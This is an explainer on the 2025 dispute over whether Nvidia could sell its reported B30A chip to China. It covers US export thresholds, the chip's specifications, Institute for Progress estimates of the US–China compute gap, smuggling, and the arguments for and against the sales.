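# The 2025 dispute over selling Nvidia's B30A chip to China

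## The chip, the export rules and Nvidia's request

In the second half of 2025 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, asked the US government for permission to sell Chinese customers a chip that press reports called the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest processor. President Trump hinted in August that he might agree, while analysts, members of Congress and senior officials objected that the sales would shrink the US lead in computing power. His administration rejected the B30A in early November, then approved an older Nvidia chip, the H200, in December.

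### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions needed to train an AI model and to run it afterward, which is called inference. The calculations happen on a processor die, a small piece of silicon that carries the chip's core circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the model, its inputs and its outputs. If the memory is slow, even a fast die spends much of its time waiting for data.

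Training an AI model requires both high processing speed and high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Inference, which means running a finished model, often depends more on bandwidth. So a chip can be poor for training but good for inference, like the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had already designed for China.

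Companies train leading models on clusters of many thousands of chips, so a buyer who cannot get the strongest chip can often make up the difference by buying more of a weaker one, at some extra cost in servers, cabling and electricity. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the think-tank analysis whose estimate of the effect on US and Chinese computing power became the centre of the dispute, therefore treats performance per dollar as a better guide than the speed of one chip. American export rules measure the single chip. Under them, a chip with half the performance at half the price counts as much weaker, even though a data centre operator could buy twice as many and get nearly the same computing power for the money.

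### The licence threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and administers US export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters complained that its first speed measure did not define an "operation". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced that measure with total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the definition in force during the dispute:

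$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, and the formula includes it because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts.

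The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced processor dies in square millimetres. A chip needs an export licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density condition, a designer could sell small, fast chips that each stay under 4,800 and leave the customer to wire more of them together. A lower tier of the rule covers some less dense chips, and part of it starts at a TPP of 2,400. Sellers can still export chips that meet these thresholds if the government approves.

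The B30A was far above all of these thresholds. Its reported TPP was about 30,000. The Institute for Progress divides that by the lower threshold of 1,600 to get 18.75, so it states that the chip would exceed the threshold "by more than 18 times". The lower threshold applies because the chip is so dense. To bring the density below 5.92 with a TPP of 30,000, Nvidia would need more than 5,000 square millimetres of silicon, roughly six times the largest die that current chipmaking equipment normally prints. The B30A's TPP was also 6.25 times the 4,800 limit, which applies whatever the density. Exceeding either limit was enough to require a licence.

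### The reported design

Nvidia's flagship in 2025 was the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip with two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would reportedly have had one die and four stacks, giving it about half the total processing performance (30,000 against 60,000) and half the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second against 8). Tom's Hardware gave its memory capacity as 144 gigabytes, also half the B300's. *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), the August Reuters story that first described the chip, reported that it would keep NVLink, Nvidia's technology for moving data quickly between processors, which is important for building clusters.

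Before the cost of additional servers and networking, a Chinese buyer of the B30A would have got around 18% more TPP per dollar than an American buyer of the B300. This is based on the Institute for Progress's prices of about $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300, or 42% of the price for half the speed. The B30A price is consistent with BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), in which two people told Reuters in September that they expected the chip to cost about double the H20, which then sold for $10,000 to $12,000. They said that Chinese technology companies saw this as a good deal.

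The table compares the B30A with the H20, the B300, the H100 (Nvidia's flagship from the previous generation, Hopper) and Huawei's Ascend 910C, the strongest Chinese alternative.

| Chip | Designer and generation | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position in China, early autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, Hopper | about 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s | Licensed by Washington, discouraged by Beijing |
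| H100 | Nvidia, Hopper | about 15,800 | about 3.4 TB/s | Barred by Washington |
| B30A (reported) | Nvidia, Blackwell | about 30,000 | 4.0 TB/s | Awaiting a US decision |
| B300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | about 60,000 | 8.0 TB/s | Barred by Washington |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 12,000 | 3.2 TB/s | On sale, in short supply |

Most of the Nvidia figures appear in both the Institute for Progress analysis and a comparison in *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), published by the Japanese bank MUFG. The MUFG comparison draws on the Institute's analysis, so it does not independently confirm the figures.

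The B30A had the same memory bandwidth as the H20. Nearly all of its advantage was in processing speed, so it would have helped Chinese companies most with training.

The size of that advantage is less certain than a ratio of 30,000 to 2,400 suggests. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the B30A's TPP reflects that 4-bit speed. In a follow-up from the same think tank, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that counting 4-bit speed overstates Blackwell's real performance relative to Hopper, because most training probably does not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. One of Reuters' sources described the B30A as up to six times more powerful than the H20, about half the Institute for Progress figure of more than 12. For training as companies did it in 2025, a figure between the two seems likely.

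The B30A is faster than Huawei's 910C, but estimates of the gap differ. The Institute for Progress puts the B30A at 2.2 times the 910C's speed. A news explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, gives the 910C a TPP of 12,032, which would make the B30A about 2.5 times as fast. Both ratios probably understate the B30A's lead. On paper, the 910C has about three quarters of the H100's TPP, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60% as well.

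### What had happened with the H20

Nvidia had already been through this process once that year with the H20, which it built for China after Washington tightened its limits in 2023. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025). That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in the lower tier.

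On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). The administration privately told chip companies that it would also restrict chips with high memory bandwidth, whatever their TPP, but BIS did not change the published rule. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the unpublished limit at 1.1 TB/s, and Reuters puts it at 1.4 TB/s. The Reuters figure fits better with the next chip Nvidia designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which has a bandwidth of 1.398 TB/s. The B30A would have exceeded both limits.

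The ban lasted about three months. The Commerce Department reversed it in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, attributes the reversal to that meeting, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of a negotiation over China's exports of rare-earth minerals. On 11 August Trump confirmed that, as an unusual condition, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. He had first wanted 20%, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

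The arrangement had little effect at first. Nvidia's late-August results contained no H20 revenue from China, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to put the 15% payment into effect, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia called the payment only a government "expectation" and warned that the arrangement could lead to litigation, according to Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*.

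Meanwhile, Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. State media alleged that the chips carried security risks, which Nvidia denied. Regulators summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain why they were buying H20s. In early September, Reuters' sources said that nobody had ordered the companies to stop, and that they still wanted the chips because Huawei and other domestic suppliers could not deliver enough. Later that month, China's internet regulator asked leading technology firms to stop even testing the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown* (Gordon, 2025). By October, the Institute for Progress was describing purchases of both chips as banned. Nvidia had spent months regaining permission to sell the H20, but its securities filings, cited by The Wire China, show that customers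 in China stopped buying it over the summer.

### "30% to 50% off"

At the 11 August press conference where he confirmed the 15% arrangement, Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and indicated that he might allow sales of a stronger chip. He said he would not make a deal over the flagship Blackwell but might over a version "somewhat enhanced in a negative way", and explained, "take 30% to 50% off of it."

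That discount would leave the B300 with a TPP of between 30,000 and 42,000, which the Institute for Progress puts at roughly 12 to 17 times the H20's. Nvidia would have had to cut the B300's TPP by 92% to get under the basic 4,800 limit. The president was describing a large exception to the rules, although his phrase makes the chip sound substantially handicapped.

Reuters published its first account of the B30A eight days later. When CNBC asked Lutnick about it, he said he was sure Huang was "pitching the president all the time" and that Trump would decide. Within days, Huang confirmed that Nvidia was talking to Washington about a new chip for China and said it was too soon to know the outcome, according to Fortune (2025).

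Nvidia never published specifications for the chip, so exactly what it proposed is uncertain. Reuters' sources described a chip with half the raw computing power of the B300 and said that the details were not final. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly shows China-specific B30 chips with 80% of the performance*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had presented the government with a version that reached 80% of a standard Blackwell's performance. The two reports may conflict less than they seem to, because the B300 is the fastest of several Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress uses an average TPP of 42,667 across the B100, B200 and B300. Eighty percent of that is about 34,000, which is not far from half the B300's TPP. But this relies on a guess about what "standard" meant, and Nvidia may equally have been discussing more than one design.

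In November, accounts conflicted over whether the B30A existed. The Information reported that Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers and that, after the White House refused permission, it was modifying the design in the hope of getting approval. Business Recorder (2025) carried Reuters' summary of that story on 7 November. The same month, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that "there is no product called B30A planned, designed, or produced" and that degraded chips could not succeed in the Chinese market.

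Read literally, the denial rules out only a product with that name, which Reuters had called tentative from the start. The denial also seems at odds with Huang's confirmation in August that he was discussing a new chip for China, though a company can discuss a chip it never makes. The reports of sample deliveries rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has shown one of the chips in public. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress told The Wire China that his team used the B30A as a stand-in, and that the analysis generally holds for any Blackwell chip with half the power of Nvidia's best chip. The claim that China could match American clusters at similar cost also depends on Nvidia charging about half as much for about half the performance.

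## How B30A sales would have changed the balance of computing power

Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist published the Institute for Progress paper on the B30A on 25 October 2025. It compares the cost of a training cluster built from B30As with that of an equally powerful one built from B300s. It also estimates how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 the United States and China would each get, with and without exports. Its headline estimate is that exports would shrink the US lead from 31x to less than 4x. This estimate depends on the cost comparison, because Chinese companies would be unlikely to buy millions of B30As if the chips were poor value.

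### The cost of an equal cluster

At the reported prices, two B30As cost $45,000 and the B300 they match costs $53,000, so the extra cost of a B30A cluster comes from the equipment around the chips.

Companies often buy AI chips in servers of eight. Nobody had published a price for a B30A server, so one estimate was based on Nvidia's previous generation. An eight-chip server cost about 10 times as much as a single chip for the H200, and about 13 times as much for the weakened H20. Applying the H200 multiple to the B300 and the H20 multiple to the B30A gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000, or 55% as much, for a B30A server. Two B30A servers would therefore cost about 1.1 times as much as the B300 server they replace. As a check, subtracting the price of the eight chips leaves $106,000 for other hardware in the B300 server and $113,000 in the B30A server, and that hardware should cost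 about the same in both.

Networking costs double, because the cluster has twice as many chips to connect. Energy costs fall to about 0.8 times, because the authors assume (again from the H200 and H20) that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. For the weights they used data on 41 clusters that had trained leading models. Servers made up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%:

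$$0.71 \times 1.1 + 0.19 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 0.8 \approx 1.24$$

A Chinese company would pay about 24% more than an American one for the same peak processing speed and memory bandwidth. The paper rounds this to 20% in its summary and says that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

The B30A's price is the least certain input. If Nvidia had charged $30,000 instead of $22,500, the same method would give a premium of about 50%. That probably wouldn't have deterred buyers, because the B30A offers 2.9 times as much processing performance per dollar as Huawei's 910C, according to Institute for Progress figures, and would still offer more than twice as much at $30,000.

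### The estimate for 2026

If weaker chips add only about a quarter to the cost of a cluster, China is limited mainly by how many it can get. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise argues that the importance of H200 sales depends on whether China gets a few hundred thousand chips or several million. Training is only part of the demand for compute. According to Carnegie, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models.

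The Institute counts chips in B300-equivalents, so a B30A counts as half. It calculates from Nvidia's revenue and average prices that the company produced 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total it had ever sold to 3.34 million. The Institute assumes that this stock grows 2.3-fold in 2026, which requires 4.34 million more. Nvidia uses 63% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all US-designed AI chips. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for all US designers in 2026.

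For China, the analysis averages two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. It then adds 50% for other Chinese designers, for a total of 167,000. It assumes that the United States gets 75% of the US-designed chips that do not go to China, and that its partners get the rest.

The authors describe the remaining steps in words, but they amount to two short formulas. Let $x$ be the number of B300-equivalents, in millions, that China buys or smuggles. If chipmakers can expand supply to meet Chinese orders, other customers lose nothing:

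$$\text{US lead} = \frac{0.75 \times 6.89}{0.167 + x}$$

If supply is fixed, every chip that goes to China comes out of the total for everyone else:

$$\text{US lead} = \frac{0.75 \times (6.89 - x)}{0.167 + x}$$

These formulas reproduce all of the paper's results.

| What China gets from US designers in 2026 | Millions of B300-equivalents | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if supply is fixed |
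|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31x | 31x |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of US output | 0.28 | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 45% of all US designers' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

The last row in the paper contains an error. According to the text, China buys 31% of planned output when supply can expand, but that would give a lead of 2.2x. The published lead of 1.6x matches purchases of 45%. The paper seems to mix up two percentages, since extra orders equal to 45% of planned output would make up 31% of the enlarged total.

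Much smaller sales would still have had a large effect. Suppose that China had bought 700,000 B30As, equivalent to 350,000 B300s, and smuggled nothing. The US lead would have been 10x instead of 31x (5.17 divided by 0.517). At $22,500 each, the chips would have cost about $16 billion. Chinese buyers had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The B30As would have provided at least four times as much processing power as those H20s for slightly less money.

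The US lead falls quickly because China's own output is small. It halves when Chinese purchases equal China's own production, which takes 334,000 B30As, or 2.4% of what US designers were expected to make. If supply can expand, American companies get the same 5.17 million B300-equivalents in every row of the table, and the ratio changes only because China has more. In the 26% case, China's total rises almost eightfold.

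B30A sales would leave American companies with fewer chips only if supply is fixed. In the 26% case, they would lose about 850,000 B300-equivalents, or 16% of their total. Conditions in 2026 look closer to fixed supply, at least for memory. In its analysis of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of its next flagship chip because of high prices and shortages, even though Nvidia has the world's largest allocation of high-bandwidth memory.

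### How much China would have bought

The B30A's specifications came from press reports, but neither formula for the national estimate includes them. They affect the estimate only indirectly, because a worse or more expensive chip would have attracted fewer orders, and the number of orders is the input with the least evidence.

The paper calls the 26% case "conservative". That figure matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls, but Nvidia has grown enormously since then, so the same share of its planned 2026 output would be about 2.3 million B30As. These would cost about $51 billion, nearly three times the total China had spent on H20s. The 45% case, which the paper uses as its baseline, would cost about $88 billion. The paper bases its case for this share on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines with government subsidies and several foreign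 suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China.

Chinese companies might not have been able to spend that much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If that ratio had held, and both sides had got similar value for money, the US lead would have settled nearer 7x than 4x. But the Council attributes China's low spending mainly to the lack of chips, so Chinese spending would presumably have risen once B30As were on sale. The 26% case seems possible but high for a first year, and the 45% case would have required a stockpiling campaign.

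Either government could also have limited the total. Washington could have capped the number of chips in each licence. Beijing was already discouraging purchases of weaker Nvidia chips, though the authors expected this to be short-lived because domestic suppliers could not meet demand. If Beijing had kept discouraging purchases, China might have bought far fewer B30As than in any of the authors' export scenarios.

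### The effect of smuggling

The 31x US lead is the estimate for a scenario in which the United States bans all exports and no chips are smuggled. At the rate of smuggling the paper estimates, the lead is only 11x to 12x before any B30A sales. From that starting point, sales in the 26% case would cut the lead by a factor of about three. They would cut it by a factor of about eight only if enforcement improved enough to stop smuggling.

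The 4% rate is based on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The Institute treats these as H100s, which makes them equivalent to 37,000 B300s, or 4% of that year's US output. It applies the same percentage to 2026 and gets 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than China's expected domestic production. The CNAS range runs from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low.

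Epoch AI has since made a more detailed estimate by combining two methods. One starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then scales up the total by assuming that investigators find about a quarter of such cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

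About 480,000 of those arrived in 2025, roughly 3.5% of the Institute's figure for US output that year, so the 4% assumption was close. The range for 2025, from 189,000 to 1.29 million, equals about 1.4% to 9% of output. At those rates, the formula for 2026 gives a US lead of about 20x to 6x before any legal sales. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

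The model's export scenarios include no smuggling. Legal B30As would probably have replaced many smuggled chips, but perhaps not the full-strength ones. In the 26% case, continued smuggling at 4% would have cut the lead from 4.0x to 3.3x.

### Later estimates of China's compute

Forecasts of Chinese production have risen since October 2025. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s. The two forecasts in the Institute's paper averaged the equivalent of about 420,000 H100s. The paper treated China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory as a tight limit on production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get around this partly by using slower memory in half of its chips and foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled.

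But forecasts for Nvidia have risen too. Epoch AI expects it to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, while the Institute's figure works out at about 16 million. The assumed 2.3-fold growth in Nvidia's stock now looks cautious, since according to Epoch AI the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Huawei's expected output is therefore still under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations had put it at under 3%, or about 5% on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

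With Epoch AI's production figures and the Institute's other assumptions, the lead without exports or smuggling is about 21x. This differs from 31x partly because Epoch AI compares chips mainly by their 8-bit speed, while the Institute's B300-equivalent uses the B300's 4-bit speed, which makes Blackwell chips count for more. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a 16-bit speed for the B300 that would give it a TPP of 40,000 instead of 60,000. Each Chinese chip would then count for 50% more. In its December follow-up on Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress gave a range of 21x to 49x for the lead without exports or smuggling, depending on which speed it used for Blackwell.

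At least for a given number of sales, the export results depend much less on the choice of unit than the 31x figure does. A B30A counts as half a B300 at any precision, and in the 26% case B30As would make up most of China's new compute. Counting Chinese chips 50% higher in that case lowers the result only from 4.0x to 3.7x.

All of these leads refer to chips acquired in a single year. The gap in existing stock was smaller, according to an estimate cited in the Institute's paper that the United States had five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a wider gap. It reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. This suggests that the 75% US share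 used in the formulas is about right.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China, including smuggled chips, and Chinese companies rent the other million abroad. A companion ChinaTalk article starts from how much compute Chinese AI models need and also reaches 2.8 million. But this agreement depends on the second article's assumption that companies use only 20% of their total capacity, which raises its estimate from a minimum of 558,000 to 2.8 million. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million.

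The computing power each country already has would reduce the effect of B30A sales. A rough calculation assumes that the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and China has 1.8 million, then adds a year of production at Epoch AI's rates. Without exports or further smuggling, the US lead at the end of the year would be about 14x. If China bought 26% of Nvidia's output, the lead would be a little under 5x. This is a smaller fall than 31x to 4x, but the end point is similar because China's purchases that year would be more than three times its existing stock.

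The Institute's formulas count a chip in an American company's data centre as American even when a Chinese company is renting it, which US rules generally allow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the rented amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the bottom of that range. Some B30As would have replaced rented chips, so the compute available to Chinese companies would have grown by less than their purchases. The Institute considers this switch only as a loss of business for American cloud companies.

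## The arguments for and against selling

Supporters and opponents of the sales mostly shared the goal of keeping an American lead in AI. Chris Miller, who wrote a book on the chip industry, made this point in August 2025 in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20. Opponents wanted to slow Chinese companies by restricting their compute, while supporters wanted to make them dependent on American technology.

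### The case for selling

Jensen Huang gives his fullest argument for selling in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they work on Nvidia's chips, they use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them, and their models run best on American hardware. Many Chinese models are free to download, so this affects buyers far beyond China. Huang fears that models tuned for Huawei's chips would lead customers in the Middle East and poorer countries to choose Huawei's hardware too.

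David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was more concerned with Huawei's revenue. He said Nvidia could win a big part of the Chinese market with a weaker chip, and explained the H20 decision by saying, "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" (Wccftech, *Nvidia H20 AI chip ban was lifted to counter Huawei*). He also said the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). This reasoning fits the H20 better than the B30A, which would have used Nvidia's newest technology.

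Supporters of selling also argue that a ban speeds up work on Chinese substitutes. Huang said in May 2025 that export controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, as Quartz reported. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same case and concludes that cutting off American chips would eventually weaken US leadership in AI.

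Revenue from China could also pay for American research. Huang estimated that the Chinese AI chip market could reach $50 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, replied during the H20 discussion that a company worth $4 trillion would keep improving its chips without another $10 billion in sales. And if supply is fixed, selling chips to China leaves fewer for other buyers, so the extra revenue would be small.

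Most supporters of chip sales did not want to sell China the machines that make chips. Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, a December 2025 interview with a technology policy analyst at the advisory firm DGA Albright Stonebridge Group, treats it as contradictory for Washington to export 5-nanometre chips while freezing controls on chipmaking tools at 16 or 14 nanometres. But doing both makes sense if the aim is for Nvidia to beat Huawei in China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the H20 decision, notes that a company competing with Huawei would want the tool controls to stay.

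Some supporters add that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told ChinaTalk that he accepted this only "on the margin". Miller noted that most of the advanced chips Taiwan makes for China go into phones and PCs, so China already depends on Taiwan without buying AI chips.

In the autumn of 2025 Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. On 5 November he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and pointed to China's energy subsidies and the prospect of "50 new regulations" from US states. Later that day he softened this in a statement to Axios, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital that America win (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). The "nanoseconds" claim is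 much easier to defend for AI as a whole than for chipmaking.

### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the claim about chips "patently false" in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that autumn. He said Nvidia's best chip was about 4 times as powerful as Huawei's best. According to the companies' roadmaps, the chip Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei planned for that year. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million to match them.

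That calculation assumes that both companies will meet their roadmaps and make only their best chips, and McGuire said the second assumption was probably inaccurate. The planned gap in memory bandwidth is also smaller, at 4x to perhaps 8x. But the conclusion holds even if the production figures are far off. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. McGuire's later analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations starts from the higher number and assumes 4 million chips in 2027. Huawei's total processing power still falls from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

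Huang argues that China can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them, because electricity is cheap there and Huawei is good at connecting large numbers of chips. White House officials reportedly found this persuasive when they compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's NVL72. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied in a letter of 12 December 2025 that the Huawei system outperforms Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips. McGuire said that government analysts had always assumed China could link its chips without losing performance. They thought China was limited by how many chips it could make, which cheap electricity does little to change.

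Evidence from 2026 mostly supports McGuire. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI puts the site, one of China's largest, at only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. About 43,000 to 64,000 B30As, depending on the number precision used for the comparison, would have matched the Horinger site's computing power. At the reported price, they would have cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion.

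One site is weak evidence about the national total, but Epoch AI's production forecasts support the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73x in 2026 to 11x in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in processing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3x to 9x. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a total gap in processing power of about 100x.

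This shortage weakens the claim that sales would take business from Huawei. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. Heim pointed out that a million H20s would have been five times Huawei's official 2025 output, and said the one thing he would ask for was a lower quantity. Sales might still take customers from Huawei later, once its factories could meet demand.

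Huang would reject this, because he thinks Chinese supply is already ample. In May 2026 he said China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a commentary on the April interview, notes that he also treats Nvidia's sales as decisive in whether Chinese developers stay on CUDA. Nvidia's sales could matter that much and still add little to China's compute only if its chips replaced Huawei's almost one for one. The production estimates make that unlikely for the next few years.

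### Dependence on Nvidia's software

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that H20 sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang similarly compares Nvidia's platform with the x86 and Arm processor designs, which customers have found hard to leave, and says that changing computing platforms is not like changing car brands.

Heim agreed that moving from CUDA to Huawei's software was painful, but he described it as a one-time cost that large companies could bear, as Google had when it switched to its own chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, made a stronger claim in December on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200. He said "chips aren't cocaine" and expected Chinese companies to switch within days or weeks once Huawei's chips caught up.

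Alperovitch's conclusion seems hasty because his examples are American companies such as Google and Amazon, which have well-developed alternatives to CUDA. By contrast, Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expect Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Chinese commentators take the risk of dependence seriously too. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, reviews what state media and writers close to policymakers said about buying the H200. The argument for buying is that it would let Chinese companies move faster. They have the engineers and the products, but limited compute slows their training and restricts how widely they can use their models. One objection is that Washington could cut off supply again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Others are that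 imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they need scale, and that foreign chips might contain back doors. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also published an interview warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and calling for a Chinese alternative.

Huang is probably right that CUDA is hard to leave, but that also gives Beijing a reason to keep companies from relying on it. Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks said that China was turning the chips down to support Huawei and had figured out the American strategy, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

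Rhodium also points out that if Washington allows stronger exports whenever Huawei improves, China can get better Nvidia chips by supporting Huawei. Chinese companies would then have a reason to invest in domestic chips even while buying American ones. Huawei was also reportedly developing software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to switch away from Nvidia later.

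The claim that bans speed up Chinese development has some support. Rhodium says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but it doubts that renewed sales would reverse this, because Chinese buyers now expect to lose access again. Heim thought China would build its own chip industry whatever Washington did, and that demand for smartphone chips would help improve its factories.

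A lack of motivation does not seem to have held Huawei back either. McGuire recalls that in 2019 Huawei designed the world's most powerful AI chip, on paper, and had TSMC make it. He says that after losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and that the one it then produced was substantially worse. This is better evidence for controls on manufacturing than for a ban on chip sales.

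By late 2026 some of the shift that Huang had warned about was happening. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live inference traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training on Chinese hardware is harder than inference, but possible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

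### Whether more compute means better models

Even a large lead in compute might not give the United States a lasting lead in models. Huang says that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms, and that China's researchers are its main advantage. He also says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China has in abundance. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had withheld the model from public release because of those abilities.

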